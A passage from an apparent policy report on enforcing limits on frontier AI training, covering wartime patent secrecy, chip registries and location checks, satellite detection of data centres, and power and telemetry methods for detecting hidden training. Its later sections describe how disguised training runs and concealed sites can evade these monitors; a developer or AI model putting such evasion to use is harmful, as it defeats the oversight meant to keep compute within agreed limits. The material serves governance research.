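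Du Pont hired the experts instead. Its dye researchers had been struggling to catch up with the Germans when a recession forced deep cuts in late 1920. David Hounshell and John Kenly Smith recount in *Science and Corporate Strategy* (1988) how the company recruited German dye chemists on generous contracts, while the German authorities tried to stop some of them from leaving. The confiscation had removed the legal obstacle to making German products, but American firms still had to pay Germans to teach them how. The occupying powers had a similar problem with Zeiss after 1945.

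### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

Hiding an invention takes less cooperation, because the inventor only has to stay silent. On July 1, 1940, 17 months before the United States entered the war, Congress revived a 1917 power that let the Patent Office withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the application secret. Under the system described in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022), an examiner who thought an invention mattered to national defence passed the application to reviewers from four government agencies. If one agency recommended secrecy, the office issued an order. Lifting it required the consent of all four.

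The inventor received a standard letter that offered no appeal. Disclosing the invention could mean two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 patents filed, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. It lifted some early and most of the rest on November 30, 1945.

The orders fell more heavily on some firms and fields than on others, which let Gross compare their effects. Firms that had received more orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. According to Gross's summary for VoxEU, it came mainly from firms that had no part in wartime research and so had no government customer. Large firms were less affected.

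The orders also held back later inventors who might have built on the secret work. Gross could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials had tended to pick the more important inventions. He compared secret patents with one another, using the fact that those filed late in the war stayed secret for less time. Patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited in later applications than those filed in 1940 or 1941, according to a digest of an early version of the study, NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*. (The initials stand for the National Bureau of Economic Research.)

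The policy did achieve its purpose. Gross searched other patents and the wider literature for new technical terms from the titles of secret patents, and found that few appeared there before the war ended. The wartime economy helped, since many inventors worked for the government or supplied it and had their own reasons to keep quiet.

### Patents on the atomic bomb

Fewer than 800 secrecy orders remained in force at the end of 1945, most of them on nuclear inventions. The government wanted to own these inventions as well as keep them secret, and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, had its own patent division. By January 1947, the division had recorded more than 5,600 inventions and filed about 2,100 secret patent applications, according to *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* by the historian Wellerstein. They covered everything from processing uranium ore to the finished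 bomb.

Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried that someone else might own a vital part of the technology. French physicists had already applied for a patent on a reactor. Wellerstein told National Public Radio (WVIA, 2008) that the government was trying to get "a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry". His article *Patenting the bomb* describes the programme as an improvised attempt at legal control.

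The government also needed patent rights from the project's own scientists. Leo Szilard, who invented the nuclear reactor with Enrico Fermi, tried to use his rights to gain a say in how the project was run. Groves told him to sign them over or leave, and Szilard signed. Getting the rights from Glenn Seaborg's team was harder, because the team had done most of its fundamental work on plutonium before it had a government contract. The team, the University of California and the government argued over the patents for a decade, until the government paid the inventors $100,000 each. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* traces a similar dispute, during and after the war, over Fermi's earlier patent on slowing neutrons.

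The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this improvised system into law. It barred new patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and it revoked existing ones with compensation. Anyone who made such an invention had to report it to the new Atomic Energy Commission. The commission could also declare other nuclear patents of public interest and license them for a reasonable fee to companies that needed them. In 1954 Congress opened civilian nuclear power to private patents but kept the ban for weapons.

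Applicants could easily word a patent to avoid that ban. In 1967 the Patent Office granted a patent on a pressure switch for "airborne ordnance devices". Wellerstein identifies it from the drawings as the switch used in the first atomic bombs. Secrecy was more durable. One application from September 1945, on a test for corrosion in nickel, probably for uranium enrichment, did not become a patent until 2004.

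None of this kept the bomb from the Soviet Union, which tested one in 1949 after its spies obtained designs from inside the project. American patents have no force abroad, and a secrecy order does not stop a foreign government that has already stolen a design. But the patents gave Washington control over its own scientists and contractors, which was a large part of what Bush and Groves had wanted.

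### Secrecy in peacetime

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the wartime power permanent. In peacetime, an agency must renew an order every year to keep it in force, and the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. But an inventor who doesn't know why officials objected will struggle to contest the order. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, points out that even the list of sensitive subjects is secret. The latest publicly available version dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats.

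In a 1980 report to the U.S. Congress, a committee found that no higher authority could review an agency head's opinion that an invention was dangerous, and that the Patent Office could not challenge it. The committee also found the inventor's right to compensation "more illusory than real". In a rare success, two inventors who had sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to documents listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

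The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives Patent Office figures showing that 6,471 secrecy orders were in force at the end of September 2024. Officials had issued 356 new orders in the previous 12 months, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. None of the new orders applied to a private inventor without government ties, and 145 were of the mildest type, which limits exports. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an unofficial web article, reports 102 new orders and 30 removals for 2025, bringing the total to 6,543, which is consistent with the official 2024 count. Orders are still rare compared with during the war. Between 2005 and 2015, the office issued about one for every 5,000 applications.

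Two orders from 1978 show how the system works in a field where researchers publish freely. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied to patent it in October 1977. Six months later he received a letter threatening him with prison if he explained its principles to anyone outside the government. The same spring, a group of inventors in Seattle learned that they could not sell their voice scrambler. It was meant for citizens' band and marine radio, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. Both cases caused an outcry in the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June and the other in October, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982).

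Officials at the National Security Agency had disagreed about whether to keep the scrambler secret. Two directorates opposed secrecy, while the one in charge of operations wanted it, according to an agency history that the cryptographer Schneier (2021) quotes in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, argued that it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. After the outcry, the agency turned to a system in which researchers voluntarily sent in papers before publication.

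A secrecy order issued after an invention is published can withhold the patent, but the public already has the invention. An order therefore could not have suppressed RSA, the best-known cipher of the period, which the government also tried to restrict. RSA appeared in a *Scientific American* column in August 1977, four months before its inventors' university applied for a patent. American law gives inventors a year after publishing to apply. Nestor argues that a patent reform that took effect in 2013 widened the problem by protecting more inventors who disclose their work before filing, especially abroad.

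### How little of frontier AI is in patents

AI companies hold patents, some on important methods. Google received a US patent on the Transformer in 2019, but its researchers had published the design two years earlier, and competitors built on it. Google has apparently never sued any of them over the patent. In 2024, OpenAI promised to use its patents only defensively.

The number of patents a country files is also a poor guide to who leads in AI. In its *Patent Landscape Report* on generative AI (2024), the World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 38,000 inventions from China between 2014 and 2023 and about 6,300 from the United States, but American companies built most of the leading models in those years. American courts have made AI patents harder to get. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected patents that merely applied ordinary machine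 learning to a new kind of data.

Nobody has measured what share of a frontier model's value comes from patented methods. But we can check whether either of the old measures would affect each thing a competitor would need.

| What a competitor would need | Compulsory patent licence, to spread it | Secrecy order, to suppress it |
|---|---|---|
| Patented methods | Removes the risk of a lawsuit, which few AI developers seem to fear | Works only if the method is not yet public |
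| Published papers and code | Adds little, since anyone can read them | Comes too late |
| Weights | Does not deliver the file | Does not apply, since a patent application need not include them |
| Unpublished training methods and data | Does not reveal them | Applies only to methods the company tries to patent |
| Experienced staff | Does not transfer their skill | Covers the invention in the order, not their general skill |

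A government that wanted to spread frontier AI would therefore have to demand the weights, code and training records. If it only wanted to use a patented method itself, it would not need to take the patent, because federal law already lets the government and its contractors use any US patent and pay the owner afterwards.

An order to share weights would go much further than the confiscation of 1918, because the weights are the finished product, while the German patents left out the catalysts. Such an order could quickly break a monopoly on an existing model. But to build the next one, the recipients would still need the training methods and probably some of the staff, as would a government that had seized a laboratory.

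Secrecy orders fit AI even less well, because they begin with a patent application. Gross notes that firms might stop applying for patents to avoid the risk of an order. A laboratory that sells access to its model would lose little by doing so, because it can charge customers for answers while keeping its training method secret. Trade-secret law already protects such methods without an application. In 2024, prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets, accusing him of copying more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres.

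Even an order that covered the right invention might not slow the company that made it. The strictest wartime orders barred a firm from selling its invention but still let the firm use it internally. A laboratory could obey such an order and keep training models with the secret method. The order would mainly hold back competitors who might have learned the method from a published patent.

Gross counts the lost follow-on inventions and the firms that left a field as costs, but a government trying to slow or halt AI could see them as benefits. But the wartime orders mainly drove out firms without government customers and affected large firms less. If AI followed the same pattern, orders would weaken start-ups and leave the frontier to the few companies that already lead it.

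The Manhattan Project's other reason for collecting patents was to keep individuals from gaining influence over policy. That reason also has little force for AI, because AI companies generally own what their employees invent at work. When Anthropic resisted the Pentagon in 2026, it relied on its contract terms and its control of Claude, and patents played no visible part.

For eight years, the Atomic Energy Act kept private companies from developing nuclear power on their own, mostly by making the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country rather than by restricting patents. Without uranium, a company could not build a reactor even if it held the patent. The equivalent for AI would be control of the chips.

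## Finding and tracking AI chips

Officials who want to license, halt or seize AI training first have to know where the chips are. The best public counts come from Epoch AI, which compiles them from company accounts, customs records, building permits and satellite images. Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because few factories can make them, and harder to track with each sale.

### From the factory to the data centre

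NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most AI chips. A chip factory, or fab, then uses light to print the circuits onto silicon discs. The finest circuits need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light from ASML's machines, which TSMC uses to make almost all of the world's advanced processors.

A processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside it, or it would spend most of its time waiting for data. Only three firms make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In the last difficult step, advanced packaging, a factory mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten write that no current alternative matches its scale or its yield (the share of chips that work). Other companies then build the chips into servers, which a cloud company or laboratory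 installs in a data centre.

Packaging is probably the best stage at which to start counting chips. No working AI chip exists before that step, and inspectors can check the total against memory sales. An H100 contains five stacks of memory, so 5 million stacks are enough for a million H100s. If 5 million stacks had been sold for H100s and an inspector found only 900,000 of the chips, the inspector could ask where the other 500,000 stacks went.

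Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a chip company may record a sale when the shipment reaches the firm that assembles the servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. TSMC's records also don't cover China's own production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Huawei now supplies China with more AI computing power than NVIDIA does, at least on paper, and the Chinese firm SMIC makes chips for Huawei without EUV machines. Inspectors could count those chips only if China let them into its factories.

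### Three tasks and where they break

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Inspectors therefore have to keep monitored sites from breaking the rules, make sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how well inspectors could still do each task if the compute limit fell, as it would have to when methods improve. They call the limit at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and express it in FLOP or as the size of a facility.

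They find no clear limit below which inspections of monitored sites would stop working. Inspectors deal with each chip individually, so lowering the limit only adds sites and raises costs. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, they can have the power to the whole building cut and check that it stays off.

Tracking new chips also remains practical. Officials would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored site, and refuse transfers to anywhere else. In the worst case, they could stop production by closing only a handful of plants. Stealing chips in transit becomes more worthwhile when a violation needs fewer of them, but there is no particular limit at which tracking becomes impossible. A secret factory could in principle make it impossible, but today such a factory would be too large and complicated to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect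 that even a simpler factory in future would be easier to spot than the data centres it supplied.

Finding hidden chips is the first task to fail, because a smaller site shows fewer signs of what it is and a larger number of ordinary buildings resemble it. The search is much easier if officials are already tracking new chips. No new chips can then reach a hidden site, so officials need to search only once, when the agreement begins.

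These conclusions are about engineering. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial obstacles, consumer graphics cards, and how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement. Any of these could defeat a technically workable system.

### Owners and addresses

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner and identified the facilities housing 15 per cent. These figures are less certain than they appear.

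The figure of 20.2 million evidently counts H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's computing capacity equals about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which puts the total at about 20 million. An inspector counting chips would get a different number, because one Google TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents and many older chips count as less than one.

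Nobody has traced the 15.7 million to their buyers, either. Epoch AI infers who owns them, mostly from financial reports. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers started from NVIDIA's statements that its biggest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, divided that revenue among those customers using analysts' estimates, and converted each share into chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese companies as a group, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

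An inspector who knows who owns the chips still needs to know where they are, and the estimated share with a known location has changed most. The 15 per cent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of an estimated 15 million H100-equivalents. By November 6, 2026, the database covered 45 per cent of the world's working AI capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 78 per cent. Later that month Epoch AI listed 96 sites. It tripled its coverage in a year using mostly public sources, so much of the capacity missing in 2025 was missing because Epoch AI had not yet examined it.

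Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace all but about a million chips, and treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is weak because estimates of the number of chips are uncertain. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90 per cent range that spans a factor of about two, and an error of only 10 per cent in the world total would be 2 million H100-equivalents. A government could also hide chips that belong to a well-known company.

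Among large countries, China's AI computing power is the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Its newer estimate, based on customs records and summarised in *AI chips*, is that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. The two estimates measure different things over different periods, but a twofold gap still leaves considerable uncertainty. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because information about the country's computing infrastructure is so limited.

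### Searching from above

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from the news, a company announcement or another database, and then looks for it in satellite pictures. Its researchers look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. After reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched pictures of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

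The cooling equipment also shows roughly how many chips are inside, because almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat:

power for computing = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Dividing the electrical power used for computing by the power used by one chip and its share of the server gives the number of chips. The estimate can be badly wrong if someone misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

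Those sites are enormous. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to estimate how small a data centre can be before satellites miss it. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that one analysis can't establish the smallest detectable site, and intelligence agencies may do better. Recognising a data centre in a given picture is also easier than searching a whole country for one.

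Sites should become easier to spot at around 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because above that size they typically need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building can still be as small as 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. The table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of smaller sites. Its last column shows how long each site would take, at 40 per cent utilisation, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the ban in the treaty by Scher and colleagues.

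| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days |

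A site with 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that satellites reliably detect, can perform a little over 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Satellites alone therefore can't enforce a much lower limit, such as the 10²⁵ in the House version of the superintelligence ban or the treaty's 10²⁴, against a developer willing to wait that long. Satellites would be much better at enforcing the 10²⁷ limit that Miotti and Aguirre propose.

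Even some large sites are hard to recognise. Epoch AI says Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips without obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. More efficient chips also allow more computing with the same power. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and uses 946 megawatts for computing. At that efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would hold nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents.

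Electricity records can also help inspectors find data centres, which draw power steadily day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and American officials have identified 137 of these mines. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, and at that size inspectors would also have to rule out ordinary businesses, of which the United States has millions.

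All these methods work much less well against someone trying to hide. A government could disguise a site or generate its electricity separately from the public grid. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could not then rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A project of that size still needs builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might report it, so protecting and rewarding whistleblowers could reveal sites that satellites miss.

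### Registries and location checks

Keeping track of a chip is easier than finding one that has been lost. A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and address, and the owner would have to report any sale, move or disposal. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some form of registry.

Inspectors could check the list without seeing every chip. If one registered chip in a hundred had gone missing, an inspector who picked 300 at random from the list would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. The chance is almost the same for a thousand chips as for a million, as long as the inspector chooses the sample. But sampling cannot detect chips that were never on the list, so registration has to begin at the factory.

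Executive Order 14110 briefly imposed a similar requirement in the United States, until President Trump revoked it. Anyone who acquired a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and total computing power. The European Union keeps a database of data centres for energy policy. Since 2024, operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report the equipment's power and the site's electricity use. The rule covers sites far smaller than satellites can reliably detect, but it doesn't require operators to list their chips, and it exempts purely military sites.

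A false address can defeat a registry, so several proposals add a technical check. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne describe one based on timing. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so

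greatest distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply after 5 milliseconds would put the chip within about 500 kilometres of the server, or 750 if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip look farther away. Using several servers can narrow the area, but ordinary network delays make the estimate less precise. The check can often confirm that a chip is in the right country or region but can't identify the building, so inspectors would still have to visit the registered address.

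If someone extracts the key, another device can respond to the check in the chip's place, and a disconnected chip doesn't respond at all. Barnett therefore recommends that governments require the next generation of chips to prove their location in order to work, with no way to turn the check off. Whoever controls the checks could then disable other people's chips, which would give foreign buyers reason to object. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown features in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that the chip had any such features.

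NVIDIA has since built a much milder version. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in, partly by timing its communication with NVIDIA's servers. The software is optional, so smugglers would not install it, though it may help honest owners keep track of their chips.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". The stricter Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced that May, originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also required exporters to report diverted chips. Because the bill covered only exports, it would have helped against smuggling but not in enforcing a halt inside the United States, where most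 of the world's AI computing power is.

### What a year's delay would cost

A government could use its legal powers to count AI chips much more accurately than Epoch AI does. The United States could order the five largest owners to declare every site, compare their declarations with the sales records of NVIDIA and the other chip designers, and send inspectors where the two differ. Large listed companies have little to gain from hiding data centres worth billions of dollars. Within months, the count would probably find well over 90% of the AI computing power in the country. The result elsewhere would depend on each government's cooperation.

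But even a nearly complete count could miss a dangerous number of chips. Missing 1 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents would leave 200,000 uncounted, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks if they were all in one place. Chips scattered among thousands of owners would be far less useful for a single training run with today's usual methods.

For this reason Barnett worries more about the absolute number of untracked chips than about their share. The five largest owners increased their share from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, which would make counting easier, but the total grew so quickly that the amount held by everyone else rose as well. Barnett points to smuggling, legal sales to smaller countries, and governments that might stockpile chips if they expected a ban. He rates losing track of existing hardware as difficult to reverse, and says that very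 wide spread might be effectively irreversible, though nobody knows how much spread would be too much.

Barnett gives no rate for this spread, but sales growth allows a rough estimate. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock keeps growing at that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 become 50 million at the end of 2026 and 125 million a year later. If 5 per cent of the total escapes tracking, each year's delay would increase the amount inspectors have to find, from 1 million to 2.5 million and then to more than 6 million.

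The same growth is a reason to start early. If every new chip went into a registry from January 2027, older chips would make up only 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power after one year, and 16 per cent after two. Someone would still have to look for the older chips, but their number would have stopped growing.

Barnett would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offer them cloud access instead. This would keep chips in fewer places, but universities and start-ups would depend on the companies that already own most of the world's AI computing power. A registry would avoid this dependence by letting small buyers keep their own chips, and a government could start one without deciding whether it will ever want a halt.

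## Telling forbidden training from ordinary use

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are being used for. One data centre may be used to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions and simulate the weather, sometimes in neighbouring racks. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues still allows inference and small training runs, so to enforce it inspectors would have to tell AI from other computing, training from inference, and forbidden training from permitted training.

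Cutting the power removes the need to tell forbidden training from ordinary use, but it also stops the chips' permitted work. Koopmanschap and Barten write that finer monitoring is meant to avoid a complete shutdown, so that permitted work continues and governments are more willing to sign an agreement.

### Six methods compared

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors have to check both that an operator's declared work is what the operator says it is and that the chips did no undeclared work. The paper describes six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually verify compliance on its own, but for now they expect that a determined state could get round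 the first three, which are technical. The other three rely on people and need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many employees know about the secret work and how loyal they are.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table draws on these ratings, except for power-off, which Ansari did not rate.

| Method | What inspectors measure | What it can prove | Maturity | Trade secrets at risk |
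|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and network measurements | Electricity use; data passing between chips | That training is probably under way | Usable where operators cooperate; needs work against cheats | Few from a slow power meter, many from network data |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a repeated piece of a run gives the same result | That the declared run took place | Needs research | Weights, data and code |
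| Limits on links between chips | Which chips can exchange data quickly | That chips can't easily join into a large cluster | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | Almost none |
| Permission codes | How much computing a chip has done | That the chip kept within its allowance | Needs research | The amount of work |
| On-site inspectors | Equipment, wiring and records | That the hardware matches the declaration | Usable now | Whatever the inspectors see |
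| Verified power-off | Whether electricity reaches the chips | That no computing is happening | Needs only meters and inspectors | Almost none |

### Power and network measurements

Training and inference leave different physical traces. Training takes about three times as much computation per token. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference doesn't produce this rhythm because customers' requests arrive irregularly.

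In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Researchers have since tested detection at three distances from the chip.

The closest test used readings that NVIDIA chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, and built a classifier to recognise training. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. They then disguised the training in 20 ways. The classifier averaged 95.2 per cent on most kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, but only 43 to 87 per cent on those designed with inside knowledge of how it worked. It did best, at 99.6 per cent or more, on disguised runs that used several chips. This is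 encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips.

These readings reach the inspector through software that the operator controls, so the method depends on tamper-proof chips that nobody makes yet. A single check of 10,000 chips that were all serving customers would also wrongly flag about 306 of them, so a regulator would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone.

An inspector with their own probe doesn't have to rely on the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million samples a second. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Their improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of four disguises. It caught 48 to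 88 per cent under the fourth, which rose to at least 98 per cent after they added a rule aimed at that disguise. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. But a probe this fast may pick up more than an inspector needs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which neural network designs and users' text were recovered from physical signals.

Putting a probe on every chip would be a huge undertaking, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole site. Taking two readings a second, the meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute observation. With 288 observations a day, an honest site would set off nearly three false alarms daily. The team therefore combined the observations into a stricter test that should wrongly flag about one honest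 site in a thousand. Only one of eight disguises worked well against the meter, and the stricter test still detected, within a day, at least 87 per cent of the runs that used it. In small-scale training, that disguise also increased the compute needed by 93 to 267 per cent.

These results are good, but they come from simulated power traces, and nobody has checked the simulated inference against a real data centre. The meter also detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, and some legitimate work has a similar rhythm, including inference on a long list of questions in bulk.

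A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computing took place, because the energy an operation uses varies with the type of arithmetic and how the chip is running. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers measured this on A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. They calculated the most hidden work that a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case it was 1.16 times everything the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. Re-running the declared work and imposing other strict conditions cut this to 0.059 times. If that figure also held for 10,000 H100s, with a combined peak speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the hidden work could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in

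10²⁴ ÷ (0.059 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 20 days.

Meters can therefore tell inspectors where to look, but they can't enforce a limit in FLOP by themselves.

Network taps could provide more detail by copying the data that chips exchange. Inspectors would then compare this data with the declared work. That data could include a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the devices and analyse the data confidentially on small, secure clusters. Engineers still have to find or design suitable taps and write software to analyse the recorded data.

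### Re-running declared work

An operator can make a training run checkable by saving the weights at intervals and recording the data used between saves. An inspector picks an interval at random, starts from the saved weights, repeats the training and compares the results. A match is strong evidence that the operator trained the model as declared. It doesn't show what other chips were doing, so Baker and colleagues propose combining re-running with power measurements to check that the declared jobs add up to the site's total.

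The checks need a lot of computing. Repeating 1 per cent of a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes 10²³ FLOP, which would occupy 100 H100s for 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. They also require the model's weights, data and code. One proposal is to run the checks on a neutral cluster that the operator and the inspector both trust, so that the inspector would not have to take the files away. Ansari still rates the method as needing research, partly because nobody has developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

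### Limits on links and permission codes

Limits built into the hardware would try to prevent violations, rather than detect them as the methods so far do. Frontier training needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and inference does not, so allowing fast links only within small authorised groups would restrict training much more than inference. One proposal would limit links outside the group to 1 gigabyte per second. But some scientific simulations need fast links too, and Ansari found no analysis of what limit would stop frontier training without restricting legitimate scientific computing. Training methods that need less communication are also making any such limit less useful.

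Permission codes would ration the computing itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues include them in their "pause button" under the name "offline licensing". A regulator would issue a signed code, which the chip would check against a built-in key. The code would give the chip an allowance that shrinks as it works. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or, in one version, slow to 1 per cent of normal speed. The extra circuits would be small. One design that Ansari describes puts 10,000 security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would add at most 400 million transistors to an H100's 80 billion, or half a per cent.

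Counting a chip's operations doesn't show what they are for, so an operator could use the same allowance to serve customers or train a model. The regulator would still need other evidence before renewing the code that lets the chip run. The main advantage is that if the operator refused inspection, the site would stop by default once its allowance ran out, without anyone having to enter it.

Permission codes would also take years to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. Foreign buyers would have the same reason to object to the codes as to compulsory location checks. Requiring several governments to approve each decision might reassure them, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

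### Inspectors and verified power-off

Inspectors could start now by comparing serial numbers with a registry, looking for new cabling, installing cameras and questioning engineers. But they can't see what a chip is calculating, and Ansari notes that periodic inspections take too much labour to provide continuous monitoring.

Where no method gives enough assurance, the treaty draft requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to keep confirming that they are off. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors can confirm that a whole data centre is off by measuring its power supply, accounting for its backup generators and perhaps taking thermal images, without seeing any of the operator's files. If only some chips are off, inspectors need cameras or a visit. Switching off a whole site also cuts off customers who use it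 for something other than AI, so the paper recommends keeping AI chips in separate buildings.

Barnett also treats shutting off power to the chips as a last resort, with inspectors from rival states confirming that the chips have no power. He warns that a shutoff would make restraint far more costly because it would end the economic benefits of inference.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

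Training and inference were easier to tell apart when training mostly meant predicting the next word of existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data by attempting a task many times. Each attempt, called a rollout, is ordinary inference. A program or another model scores the attempts, the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely, and the updated model tries again.

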